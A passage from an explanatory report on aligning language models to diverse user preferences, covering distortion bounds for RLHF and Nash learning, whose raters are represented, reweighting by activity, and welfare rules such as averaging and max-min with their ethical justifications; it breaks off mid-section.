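Shirali and colleagues tested the consistent loss on Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta. They used about 161,000 training pairs from HH-RLHF and simulated three types of user, who preferred long, short or medium-length text. For the standard method, one random type labeled each pair. For the consistent loss, the researchers drew new choices from all three types until they agreed. They then measured how often each model ranked test pairs in the same order as the true average reward:

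| | Standard training | Training on agreed labels |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 89.6% | 93.9% |
| Policy (DPO) | 67.4% | 71.7% |

The gain appeared in all five repetitions. But the simulated users could answer as many times as necessary, so the researchers never had to discard a pair. The test confirms that agreed labels are more informative but does not show whether they are worth their cost when the budget for human judges is fixed. The standard reward model was also correct about 90% of the time, so ignoring the differences between users did limited damage in this case.

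### How bad the result can be

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much users can lose when developers train on data that hide who preferred what. Their measure, distortion, is the highest average utility any permitted policy could achieve divided by the average utility of the policy the training method produces, in the population where this ratio is largest. A distortion of 2 means that users might get only half the achievable average utility. They assume that utilities run from 0 to 1 and that a person picks one response over another with probability σ(s × utility gap), where a larger s means that people more reliably pick the response they like better.

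If each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

D = (s / 2) × (1 + e^(−s)) / (1 − e^(−s))

Suppose people pick a worthless response over a perfect one 1% of the time. Then s is about 4.6 and D is 2.34, so no method can guarantee more than 43% of the achievable average.

In the proof, a small minority gets a utility of 1 from one special response and nothing from the others. The majority gets nothing from the special response and a tiny utility from each of the others. With the right group sizes, every response wins exactly half its comparisons, so the data don't reveal which response is special. Its average utility is still D times that of the others, but the comparisons don't show this because σ compresses the minority's strong preference. With many responses, a method is unlikely to find the special one by guessing.

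Nash learning from human feedback achieves this bound. Instead of fitting a reward, it looks for a policy that wins at least half its comparisons, on average, against every other permitted policy. RLHF and DPO do worse:

| Method | No limit on distance from the reference policy | With a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | D | D |
| RLHF and DPO | More than D, at most D² | Can grow exponentially with s |

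Gölz and colleagues derive the upper bounds by enclosing σ between two straight lines, which lets them convert win rates into limits on average utility. Each conversion loosens the bound by a factor of D. Nash learning requires one conversion and RLHF requires two, which gives D². When s is 4.6, D² is 5.5.

The exponential case involves a popular response that appears in most comparisons but that the reference policy almost never produces. The policy is in effect left with two other responses, one that the majority likes a little and one that only a tiny minority loves. Their rewards depend mainly on how often each loses to the popular response. If the minority's favorite loses slightly less often, it gets the higher reward, and the policy produces it almost all the time. RLHF then favors a tiny minority over the majority, the reverse of the Pell Grant case. The example requires the responses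 in the comparisons to differ greatly from those the reference policy produces. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the two match.

A better worst-case guarantee does not ensure a better result in every case. With no penalty, Nash learning would also choose medium summaries in the three-type example, because medium narrowly beats both alternatives. Users would get an average reward of 1, although 1.33 was possible.

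The guarantee for Nash learning also covers only the population as a whole, so a subgroup can do much worse. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends it to groups that the system can recognize, including overlapping ones such as women and coffee experts. Its algorithm trains a single conditioned policy from one comparison per user. With enough data, the policy's distortion is at most D for every listed group, measured against the best single policy for that group. This bound cannot be improved if the group labels reveal nothing about preferences. If nearly all members of a group share a favorite response and the policy can always give it to them, the group's distortion approaches 1.

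Brodkey and colleagues tested the algorithm on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, from which they simulated one comparison per person. They evaluated six groups, including everyone together and groups defined by age, gender and coffee expertise. The worst-off group had an average distortion of 1.08 under the algorithm, 1.28 under Nash learning and 1.12 when the coffee was chosen at random. Nash learning raised average satisfaction across the whole population compared with random choice, but lowered it for several of the groups. The researchers picked the groups partly by looking at a reserved sample of the ratings, so the gain might be smaller for groups chosen without that knowledge.

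## Whose preferences are represented

An average over user types depends on how the population is weighted. A developer can choose the weights openly or let them follow from who supplied the training data. The choice matters most for a single policy shared by all users, but it also affects a policy conditioned on the user, because a system learns little about the preferences of people who gave it no feedback.

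### Candidate populations

Paid raters are the easiest population for a company to reach, but there are often few of them. OpenAI trained InstructGPT with 40 contractors. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, count 115 annotators behind the 169,352 comparisons in HH-RLHF, or almost 1,500 each. Even a random sample of 40 people would have a 45% chance of missing a group that makes up 2% of the population, and paid raters are not a random sample. Dai (2026), in *Who is the public?*, notes that academic studies typically pay at most $10 an hour, below the minimum wage in 30 US states. She and other researchers at a workshop on public feedback were unsure how this affects who takes part.

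A company might prefer to average over all its current users. Their conversations show how people use the product outside a study but leave out people who avoid AI. Dai describes polls in which AI experts and users of Claude were generally positive about AI, while a demographically representative sample of Americans was generally negative.

The citizens of a country are a natural population for a public service, and a census gives each group's share of the population, which a sample should match. The widest candidate is everyone the system affects, including people who never use it, such as the two colleagues who receive a forwarded meeting summary in a style they dislike. This population is also the hardest to sample, because nobody has a list of everyone an assistant affects. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) applies the idea of representing everyone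 affected to the speed of AI development. It proposes a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of AI companies and national governments.

### How activity changes each group's share

A company that learns from clicks or ratings gives more weight to the people who click or rate most, even if it never decided to. A type's effective share of the feedback is

(share of users × feedback per user) / (the same product, summed over all types)

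Suppose the three types in the summary example are still equally common and have the same tastes, but each type A user rates eight summaries a week and each type B or C user rates one. Type A then supplies 80% of the ratings, and types B and C supply 10% each. If the developer maximizes average reward weighted by these shares and β is 1, the shared policy produces long summaries 85% of the time. A's expected reward rises from 1.74 to 3.51, while B's falls from 1.74 to 0.30 and C's from 0.26 to 0.09.

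In *InitGen*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) report on the phone company OPPO's assistant, Xiaobu, which has over 150 million monthly users. When a user opens Xiaobu, it suggests a few things to ask, and the developers train it on whether the user clicks any of them. In one test, users with an above-average click rate saw 23% of the suggestions but supplied 43% of the clicks.

To reduce this imbalance, the researchers sort users into groups by how often they use the assistant and give each training example the weight

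σ(overall click rate − click rate of the user's group) + 0.5

Both rates are in percent. In the test, the overall rate was 1.06%. The more responsive users clicked on 2.01% of suggestions and the less responsive users on 0.78%. If each were treated as a group, the more responsive users would get a weight of 0.78 and the less responsive users a weight of 1.07. These weights would lower the more responsive users' share of the clicks from 43% to 35%. The correction is mild by design, since every weight lies between 0.5 and 1.5.

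Shi and colleagues then randomly assigned users to a model trained with or without the weights:

| Users | Click rate without weights | Click rate with weights |
|---|---|---|
| Less responsive | 0.78% | 0.85% |
| More responsive | 2.01% | 2.03% |
| All | 1.06% | 1.12% |

The less responsive users' click rate rose by 9% in relative terms (8% from the unrounded counts). The more responsive users' rate rose by 1%, which is small enough to be chance. So the reweighting helped the users whom the earlier training had served least, without visibly hurting the others. However, a click means only that a suggestion attracted someone, and it may not have been useful. The weights also only partly correct for unequal activity, and deliberately giving a group more weight than its share of users would go further.

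### Presence, prediction and a say

People can mean three things when they say that an AI system represents a group: that the sample of raters includes members of the group, that the system predicts their preferences accurately, or that they have a say in the rules it follows. Each can occur without the other two.

Zhang and colleagues give an example of how a rater can be in the sample without her preference being represented. A user writes "I'm struggling with a loss", and some people would prefer a reply that draws on their faith, while others would prefer a secular one. If a religious rater sees four candidate replies and all of them are secular, the developer can learn from her choice which reply she likes best, but not that she wanted one that drew on her faith. She also has no influence over the rules.

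A system can also accurately predict the preferences of people who are absent from its data and had no say in how it behaves. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a test of the Model Spec, the company's document on how its models should behave. OpenAI asked about 1,000 people to rank responses and had a model rank the same responses according to the Spec. On average, people agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time, although OpenAI had written the Spec before asking them.

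Company staff can influence a model's behavior for all its users without rating any responses. Carlsmith (2026), in *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions*, describes helping to write Claude's constitution as an Anthropic employee. The model may still answer in a style that a writer of the constitution dislikes, since the document has to serve other people too.

### Whom models reflect by default

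A model with no information about the user will still give answers that are closer to some people's views than to others'. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and Ladhak, 2023) was an early attempt to measure this with US opinion polls. It compared models' answers with those of 60 demographic groups on topics from abortion to automation. The gap between models and groups was about as large as the gap between Democrats and Republicans on climate change. Some models trained on human feedback leaned left, and the groups whose views models matched poorly included widowed people and people over 65.

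More recently, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, tested 23 open-weight models, which anyone can download, as judges of text. Developers increasingly use models instead of human raters for this task, and if a judge has a default viewpoint, that viewpoint can enter the training data of other models. The researchers used 43,402 ratings by 971 people, who had scored the intimacy of tweets, the offensiveness of Reddit comments and the politeness of work emails on five-point scales. Each model rated the same texts, and the researchers recorded the probability it gave to each point on the scale.

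They compared whole distributions because groups that disagree can still have the same average. In one example, four men and four women rated the same comment, and both groups averaged 2.5 out of 5. The men all chose 2 or 3, while two women chose 1, one chose 3 and one chose 5. To measure the difference between two distributions, the researchers multiply the share of ratings that would have to move to turn one into the other by the number of points they would have to move. They divide this by four, the largest possible value, and subtract the result from one, so identical distributions score 1. The men and women in the example score 0.75.

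The models matched White and college-educated raters best. Among base models, which are not trained to follow instructions, the average score was 0.089 higher for White raters than for Black raters. That gap is equivalent to moving about 36% of the probability by one point on the scale. Among instruction-tuned models, the gap was 0.047, equivalent to moving about 19%. Scores for men and women were almost the same. Base models were generally closest to the oldest raters, and most instruction-tuned models were closest to the youngest.

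The measure makes the racial gap among base models look larger than it is, so the results don't establish that instruction tuning halves the gap. Base models tend to spread their probability over the whole scale. An even spread scores 1 against five raters who each choose a different point, but only 0.70 against a single rater who chooses the middle. Groups with more raters per text therefore look better matched, and many texts had only one Black or Asian rater. When Occhipinti and colleagues kept one random rating per group for each text, the gaps among base models shrank substantially and a few reversed. The racial gaps among instruction-tuned models shrank too, but all of these models still matched White raters better.

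Which groups a model's default viewpoint matches best also depends on the task. On offensiveness, the White-Black gap among instruction-tuned models was only 0.023, and 9 of the 12 models were closest to raters with a high-school education or less. Adding a group label to the prompt does not reliably correct this default and can make the match worse for minority groups.

Zhang and colleagues found a default viewpoint in ordinary chatbot answers too. They used the polling company YouGov to survey 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel advice, and chose among four responses to each. The researchers wrote or selected three of the four to vary along known dimensions of human values. One dimension runs from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and another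 from "survival" values, which emphasize economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, which emphasize individual autonomy.

People varied widely within every country, with the largest number near the middle. The researchers tested 21 models, all leading at the time, and their answers in English were almost all secular and self-expressive. Only 41% of people scored at least as high on both dimensions as the lowest-scoring models. The bias was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models leaned toward traditional and survival values. Another model, GPT-4o, classified the answers and agreed with the researchers' labels 80–91% of the time, so the percentages are approximate. But errors of that size don't easily explain why the 21 models clustered together.

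### Wider samples of raters

Researchers have tried to correct narrow samples by recruiting more people from more places. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries, including samples of 300 each in the UK and the US, matched to census data on age, gender and ethnicity. Participants described their values and what they wanted from an AI system. They then held 8,011 conversations with 21 models, often on controversial subjects, and rated the responses on a sliding scale. An anonymous identifier links each rating to the participant's profile. Few other datasets have this link, and *PRISM-X* (2026), a follow-up on personalized training, still relies on it.

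A model's popularity depended on who rated it. One model ranked seven places lower among participants from Asia than it did overall, and another ranked seven places higher among participants from Africa. Kirk and colleagues then simulated choosing a single model for everyone. They drew random groups of 10 to 100 people from the US sample, let each group pick the model it rated highest, and calculated how well that model suited the rest. Smaller groups were more likely to pick a worse model, and all-male groups tended to pick models that suited other people less well.

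The models picked by groups of 100 White people suited the US sample as a whole slightly better than those picked by representative groups, but suited non-White people worse. A higher average can therefore leave a minority worse off. Participants chose even the most popular model only 45% of the time when they compared it with three random alternatives.

Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that their participants were still disproportionately White, Western and educated, and that all of them spoke English. Zhang and colleagues addressed the language problem with Community Alignment, a dataset from Meta:

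| | HH-RLHF | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Raters | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Median conversations per rater | Unknown | 6 | 26 |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |

The raters came from the same five countries as the survey and earned between $28 and $90 an hour. A subset of 2,215 people is balanced on age, gender and ethnicity within each country. At least ten people rated each of 2,582 prompts, so developers can see how much people disagree about the same responses. Having more conversations per person also makes it easier to learn individual preferences, and developers need choices linked to the same person to correct for hidden disagreement.

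Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether a wider sample of people changes the finished model in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*. They collected 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, who judged responses to prompts about gender. Men rated the responses as 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them as 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. They then trained seven models on equal amounts of feedback from contrasting groups. Models trained on women's feedback produced less toxic text than models trained on men's, by about 3 percentage points. Scores for emotional awareness were about 5 points higher with feedback from liberals than from conservatives, and about 5 points higher with feedback from White participants than from Black participants.

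These results show that the source of the feedback affects a model's behavior, but not that one group's feedback is better. GPT-4o-mini scored the outputs, and although it agreed with human experts 85% of the time, its scores may reflect a default viewpoint. How disagreement among raters was handled also had a larger effect than which group gave the feedback. Training on every individual rating reduced toxicity by 24 points, compared with 16 points for training on the majority vote. A developer could therefore recruit a diverse group of raters and still lose much of the benefit by reducing their ratings to a majority vote.

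### Public input on the rules

AI companies have also asked members of the public what rules a model should follow. According to Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*, the company and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, invited about 1,000 American adults in 2023 to help pick rules for a chatbot. The sample was roughly representative by age, gender, income and geography. Participants could vote on existing rules or add their own, on a platform that governments have used for public consultations. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) presents the exercise as part of a method for using public input in training. Participants could influence the rules without rating any of the model's responses, though a vote for an unpopular rule might have no effect.

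OpenAI's 2025 exercise worked in the opposite direction, from responses to rules. The participants came from 19 countries, with about a third living in the United States, and had to be able to read English. Each reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts, ranked four responses to each, and explained the rankings. Participants disagreed with the Model Spec most often on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Researchers and a reasoning model turned these disagreements into proposed changes to the Spec.

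OpenAI adopted some of the proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest. It was less likely to accept changes to its higher-ranking rules, and it did not check the final proposals with participants. It says it kept control partly because participants judged single responses and did not consider risks such as large-scale political persuasion. Still, participants had little power over the outcome beyond providing evidence about public preferences. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI says it is investing in more public feedback of this kind.

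### Does demographic balance produce a balance of preferences?

Most efforts to widen the pool of raters balance it by age, gender and ethnicity, because a census provides targets for these traits. A pool balanced this way can still misrepresent the population's preferences. Suppose people who want short summaries make up a third of men and a third of women, but only a tenth of the people who sign up for rating work, because they have little spare time. A sample with equal numbers of men and women would contain far too few of them.

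There is good evidence that demographic traits predict preferences only weakly. Ali and colleagues measured agreement among raters of the same gender, ethnicity or political leaning, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement on toxicity ranged from 0.33 to 0.44. Occhipinti and colleagues cite earlier research in which demographic labels predicted a person's ratings less well than their past ratings or stated values did.

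Even a sample with exactly the right mix of preferences can fail to capture them if the responses on offer are too similar. Developers usually generate the candidate responses independently of one another. Zhang and colleagues found that only 15% of sets of four such responses to everyday prompts included one that expressed traditional values. When they asked a single model to write four responses together that "represent diverse values", that share rose to 60%, and the share of sets with a response expressing survival values rose from 30% to 53%.

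The researchers then tested how much this affects training. For each prompt from PRISM, they had GPT-4o choose the response closest to a particular set of values, such as traditional or self-expression values. This simulates raters who all hold those values and apply them consistently. With PRISM's original responses, which came from 21 models, fine-tuned models expressed the chosen values hardly more often than before. With the more varied responses from one model, they beat the original model in around 70–90% of comparisons. Changing the raters could not have produced this improvement, because the simulated raters already held the chosen values.

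Demographic balance can be justified even if members of a group disagree. Ali and colleagues found differences between groups large enough to change the behavior of trained models, and in the PRISM simulation, leaving a group out tended to make its members worse off. Low agreement within a group is also a reason to recruit more of its members, since one person cannot represent the rest. And a developer can balance a sample by age and gender before collecting any ratings, whereas balancing it by preferences requires already knowing them.

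Another argument for balance doesn't depend on prediction. Kirk and colleagues treat participation as a matter of justice, so in their view people have a claim to be heard even if a model could guess their answers. But they concede that participation in PRISM "remains thin", because raters do not usually share in the profits or other benefits of the systems they help train.

Demographic balance therefore helps avoid leaving groups out, but it is a poor substitute for measuring preferences. A developer can recruit a balanced sample of raters, show them varied responses, and compare their choices with those in a representative survey, such as the one by Zhang and colleagues. If traditional answers are much less popular among the raters than in the survey, the developer can recruit more people who prefer such answers or give those people's ratings more weight.

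## How much each user type should count

Even a developer who knows exactly what every type of user wants has to decide how to trade one type's reward against another's. The objective J(π) averages the types' rewards, weighting each type by its share of the population, p(u). Other rules are possible, and when all types share one policy, a different rule can lead to the opposite result.

### Four rules and the summaries they select

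Let R_u(π) be the expected reward that policy π gives a user of type u. If we leave out the penalty for moving away from the reference policy, four common rules are:

- **Average:** maximize Σ_u p(u) R_u(π).
- **Max-min:** maximize min_u R_u(π), the reward of the worst-off type.
- **Nash welfare:** maximize Π_u R_u(π)^p(u). For equally common types, this means maximizing the product of their rewards.
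- **Random dictatorship:** draw a user at random and produce that user's favorite response, so π(y) is the share of users who like y best. This is the simplest proportional scheme.

In the summarization example, where A wants long summaries, B short ones and C, only mildly, medium ones, the four rules give these results:

| Rule | Short | Medium | Long | A's reward | B's reward | C's reward | Average |
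|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 50% | 0% | 50% | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Max-min | 0% | 100% | 0% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Nash welfare | 17% | 67% | 17% | 1.33 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 1.11 |
| Random dictatorship | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.67 | 1.67 | 0.33 | 1.22 |

Under the average, any mix of short and long summaries does equally well, and the table shows the even split. Under max-min, only C matters, because no policy gives C more than it gives A or B. Nash welfare gives a result between these two. If medium summaries have share m and the rest is split evenly between short and long, A and B each get 2 − m and C gets m. The product (2 − m)² × m is largest when m is two thirds.

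*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the appeal of Nash welfare with two responses. One is worth 2 to everyone, and the other is worth 3 to half the users and 1 to the rest. The averages are equal, but Nash welfare favors the one everyone likes.

*Projection Optimization* (2025) places such rules in a single family, where the developer maximizes (Σ_u p(u) R_u^q)^(1/q). Setting q to 1 gives the average, the limit as q approaches 0 gives Nash welfare, and the limit as q approaches minus infinity gives max-min. In the example, the share of medium summaries is 0% when q is 1, 40% at 0.5, 67% at 0 and 83% at −1. By setting q, a developer can choose how much extra weight to give the types that are doing badly.

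Under random dictatorship, nobody gains by lying about their favorite, so *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) uses it as the main example of a rule that resists manipulation. Averaging lacks this property. If type C users claimed that medium summaries were worth 3 to them instead of 1, the average rule would produce only medium summaries, and C's true reward would rise from 0 to 1.

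But random dictatorship ignores everything except first choices. Suppose a long summary that opens with a short one is worth 3.9 to A and B and 0.9 to C. Every type would do much better with it than with the lottery, but random dictatorship would never produce it. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes a more flexible proportional scheme. It uses pairwise comparisons to estimate how the population could be divided, matches the policy to that division, and lets the developer shift probability toward a response that beats every other by majority vote.

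*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) objects that averaged objectives systematically fail minority groups. The example suggests that the cause is mild preferences rather than small numbers. C is as common as A or B but gets nothing under the average because its preference is mild and theirs are strong. The average would favor even a small group if its preferences were strong enough.

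### The argument that only averages qualify

Shirali and colleagues argue that a developer who learns from choices has to use a weighted average. Bradley-Terry choices depend only on reward gaps, so adding a constant c(u) to all of type u's rewards doesn't change the probabilities of that type's choices. The constant can differ between types, and no number of choices will reveal it.

They then require an acceptable rule to rank the responses the same way whatever the constants are, because otherwise the ranking would depend on something the developer made up. They also assume that rewards can take any value within some range and that the rule is well behaved, for example that small changes in reward never make the combined score jump.

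The proof is short. Let f be the rule that combines the types' rewards into one score, and let r₁ and r₂ be the lists of all types' rewards for two responses. Shirali and colleagues reason that the gap between the two scores can depend only on the gaps between the rewards:

f(r₂ + c) − f(r₁ + c) = ψ(r₂ − r₁)

Choosing c = −r₁ gives f(r) = f(0) + ψ(r). Substituting this back gives ψ(r + Δ) = ψ(r) + ψ(Δ), and the only well-behaved functions that satisfy this equation are weighted sums. So f must be a weighted sum of the types' rewards, plus a constant.

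The equation requires slightly more than an unchanged ranking. The exponential of the average reward is not a weighted sum, but it also ranks responses the same way whatever the constants are. However, the differences between its scores change with the constants, so under the usual penalty the trained policy would change too. Whether we require the equation or only an unchanged ranking, an acceptable rule has to rank responses as some weighted average would.

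Max-min fails the test. Suppose we add 5 to all of C's rewards, so that short, medium and long summaries are worth 5, 6 and 5 to C. C's choices stay the same, but C now gets at least 5 from any policy, while A and B can get at most 4. C's rewards therefore no longer affect the max-min policy, which splits the summaries evenly between short and long. If we instead subtract 10 from all of A's rewards, max-min produces only long summaries. Users make the same choices under the original rewards and both shifted versions, but max-min produces a different policy for each.

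Nash welfare also fails, because it no longer selects medium summaries after we add 5 to C's rewards. The average passes, because the same change raises every summary's average reward by 1.67, which doesn't change their ranking.

The theorem allows unequal weights. Shirali and colleagues consider it natural to weight each person equally, but they accept that a policymaker might want disadvantaged people to count for more. In the example, each C user would have to count more than twice as much as each A or B user for the average to favor medium summaries.

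### Finding a zero point

A rule is required to ignore the constants because the evidence doesn't reveal them, not because using them would be unjust. A doctor who knows how much each patient would benefit from a treatment, but not how sick each one is, cannot give priority to the sickest. Giving them priority might still be right, and she has a reason to find out who they are. Similarly, the theorem shows that max-min needs information that choices between responses do not contain.

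One way to set a zero point is to measure each type's reward relative to its own least favorite response, which cancels the unknown constant. The theorem does not cover this rule because it applies only to rules that score a response from that response's rewards alone. Shirali and colleagues point out that the theorem does not cover Borda count for the same reason.

In the example, every type's least favorite summary already has a reward of 0, so max-min would pick medium summaries whatever constant we added. But the result now depends on which responses are on the list, including ones the policy never produces. Suppose the developer adds a garbled summary, which A and B rate at 0 and C rates at −5. C's rewards for the original summaries, measured from this new minimum, become 5, 6 and 5, and max-min switches to an even split between short and long summaries.

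A developer could also measure each user type's gain relative to the reference policy. When that policy produces the three lengths equally often, no other policy makes all three types better off, so max-min would leave the model unchanged.

Economists often use an outside option, meaning what a person would do without the product. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) assumes one that is worth zero to every user. For summaries, it might be reading the whole document. If people also compared summaries with this option, their choices would show how much better or worse than it each summary is. But the option may not be equally good for everyone. A slow reader loses more without a summary than a fast reader does, and setting the option to zero for both hides this difference.

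Other researchers set the zero point by assuming a particular form for the reward model. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2026) acknowledge that people's choices don't determine a constant in each group's reward. They remove this constant by assuming that every group's reward is a weighted sum of known features, with restrictions on the weights. Halpern and colleagues describe similar linear models in which, under mild conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to recover the whole distribution of types, so a developer could train for any welfare rule. In these models, a response whose features are all zero is worth zero to everyone. Nobody has measured whether this convenient convention matches how well off people are.

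### Comparing one person's reward with another's

Averaging users' rewards requires a common unit but no zero point. The Bradley-Terry model supplies the unit by assuming that everyone's choices are equally noisy. One point of reward is then the gap between two responses at which a person picks the better one 73% of the time.

Suppose two people would benefit equally from getting the right length, but one chooses with half as much noise. The model assigns that person rewards twice as large, and so twice the influence on the average. This is reasonable if people are decisive because they care more, but they may also be decisive because they know the subject better or spend more time on each comparison.

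*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) describes how the Bradley-Terry model is used to rate players from game results, where each player's ability is fixed and the randomness comes from the game. With preferences, much of the noise comes from the person choosing, and it varies from person to person. Noise can also depend on the pair of options. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026), a study of random choice, emphasizes that people sometimes waver because two options are hard to compare, even when one is much more valuable.

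These differences can reverse the result. If C's choices were more than twice as noisy as A's and B's for the same stakes, medium summaries would have the highest average value instead of the lowest. They would also have the highest average if each person's utilities were scaled to run from exactly 0 to 1, which Gölz and colleagues note was often done in older work on voting. Medium summaries would then average 0.5 and the others 0.33.

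Asking for ratings instead of choices does not solve the problem. *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (2022) explains that people may use the same scale differently, and that averaging gives more weight to those who spread their scores more widely. Shared examples of a correct and an incorrect answer might fix the ends of the scale in a task such as translation, but they would help less with summary length, where there is no correct answer. *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025), which uses clinicians' judgments about mental health care, adjusts for these differences by fitting a separate offset and slope for each annotator. A slope can correct for someone who uses extreme scores, but it cannot show whether that person does so out of habit or because the question matters more to them.

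Standard training on anonymous choices makes the opposite mistake and gives decisive users too little weight. Aouad and colleagues analyze the case where rewards are weighted sums of features and the differences between responses are normally distributed. The fitted preference weights are then an average across users, each counted in proportion to the variance of their choices. For a single comparison, that variance is 0.25 if the user picks each response half the time and 0.02 if they pick one response 98% of the time. Users who are nearly certain of their choices therefore have almost no influence. We have no reason to expect this error to cancel the one in the Bradley-Terry units.

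The problem of units also weakens the argument against max-min. If noise can differ between types, choices determine neither the zero point nor the unit of each type's utility. A developer who rejects every rule that depends on something choices leave open must then reject weighted averages too, unless one type has all the weight. Amartya Sen proved a similar result in *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970). Kenneth Arrow had shown that, under a few modest conditions, the only rule for combining people's rankings is to let one person decide. Sen showed that the same is true for numerical utilities if they cannot be compared between people.

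Sen responded by looking for partial comparisons. We may not know exactly how C's unit compares with A's and B's, but we may be confident that it is between half and twice as large. Throughout that range, medium summaries never have a higher average than short and long ones, so the average still gives a clear answer. If the range extended to three times as large, the average would no longer give a clear answer.

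### What the ethical arguments support

Averaging and max-min both have well-known philosophical defenses, and each defense depends on assumptions about what the numbers mean.

The economist John Harsanyi defended averaging with a thought experiment about people who do not know who they will be. According to Neuman's summary in *Justice After Identity* (2026), someone who maximizes expected utility and has an equal chance of being anyone will choose the policy with the highest average utility. With a one-in-three chance of being each of types A, B and C, this person would prefer the even split of short and long summaries, worth 1.33 on average, to medium summaries, worth 1.

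Aouad and colleagues justify averaging with Harsanyi's 1955 theorem. Suppose that individuals and society all rank risky prospects by expected utility, and that society is indifferent between two prospects whenever every individual is. Then society's utility must be a weighted sum of individual utilities, though the theorem does not determine the weights. Sen objected that Harsanyi's utilities represent choices under risk and may not measure how well off people are. Bradley-Terry rewards get their units from the noise in people's choices, not from the gambles they would accept, so the theorem does not directly justify averaging those rewards.

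John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), also imagined people choosing principles without knowing their own position, but he thought they would not gamble on which position they would get. They would allow social and economic inequalities only if these benefited the least advantaged. As Neuman puts it, gains for some cannot simply make up for severe losses to others.

Researchers often cite this tradition in support of max-min, but Rawls was writing about a society's basic institutions and identified the least advantaged by their share of goods such as income and opportunity. Type C is "worst off" in the example only because it does not care much about summary length. A billionaire who cared equally little about it would also count as worst off. Mukherjee and colleagues prove a lemma, within their model, that the worst-off group is the one whose own ideal policy is most evenly spread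 across responses, which would make it the group closest to indifference. The lemma cannot hold for every choice of zero point, because adding a constant to a group's reward can change which group is worst off without changing any group's ideal policy.

A Rawlsian argument is more convincing when the losses are serious and fall on people who are already disadvantaged, as when a college admissions chatbot fails to mention the Pell Grant. Gabriel, a researcher at Google DeepMind, takes a Rawlsian approach in an essay on justice and AI. He argues that egalitarian norms apply to AI systems in some settings, and that developers should pay particular attention to how those systems affect the worst-off.

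Ronald Dworkin's 1981 essays on equality raise a different problem for max-min. He considered a person who deliberately acquires expensive tastes and then needs more than others to be equally satisfied. Dworkin thought it unfair to leave others with less because of this, but max-min does so. Suppose type A users come to dislike medium summaries, so that these are worth 0 to them instead of 1. Max-min then produces long summaries 20% of the time and medium ones 80% of the time, and the rewards of B and C fall from 1 to 0.8. A users would also gain by only pretending to dislike medium summaries, since their true reward would rise from 1 to 1.6.

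Dworkin favored giving people equal resources and holding them responsible for their own tastes. Random dictatorship is similar because it gives each user an equal share of influence over the responses, however hard they are to please. Dworkin treated disabilities differently from tastes, so a user who needs short summaries because of an impairment has a stronger claim than one who merely likes them, even if both make the same choices.

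The idea of a claim also leads to approaches that are not based on reward. In *A Matter of Principle?*, Gabriel and Keeling (2025) object that standard alignment goals, such as following people's intentions or being helpful, honest and harmless, do not adequately address the need to justify an AI system to the people it affects. In a talk on the same work at the University of Oxford, Gabriel proposed aligning systems with principles that come out of fair processes. On this view, a developer should choose between averaging and max-min through a procedure that people with different values could accept, rather than on mathematical grounds alone.

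*The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a talk that builds on Gabriel's approach, adds the philosopher John Broome's principle that fairness requires respecting claims in proportion to their strength. It uses this principle to argue for some randomness in automated decisions. A language model already draws its responses at random, so a developer could give stronger claims a larger share of the responses without shutting out weaker ones. But someone would still have to judge which claims are stronger, because that can't be inferred from choices between responses.

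### Training a shared policy for the worst-off group

Chakraborty and colleagues turned max-min into a training method, MaxMin-RLHF, in 2024. They sort the judges into groups and fit a separate reward model to each group's choices. They then train a single policy to maximize

min_u [(average reward for group u) − β × KL(π, π_ref)]

In the summary example, the max-min policy is the one a system would give to a user it knew to be type C. In general, a max-min policy is also the best policy for some weighted average, so the rule in effect determines the population weights, and in this example it puts all the weight on C.

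The method depends on accurate reward models, which are hardest to train for small groups. Mukherjee and colleagues repeated one of the original tests, in which a simulated majority preferred positive film reviews and a minority preferred concise ones. The minority's score fell with its share of the data and came close to the majority's only when that share was about 20%.

SharedRep-RLHF keeps the max-min objective but learns the groups' reward models together. It uses everyone's choices to learn a common set of features, then learns how much each group cares about each feature. In the paper's analysis, the error in a group's reward model shrinks with the square root of the total number of comparisons, while MaxMin-RLHF's error shrinks only with the square root of the number of comparisons from that group.

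They tested both methods on film reviews and on school mathematics problems. In the mathematics test, the simulated majority cared mostly about brevity, and the minority mostly wanted answers that teach by asking guiding questions. The minority's average scores were:

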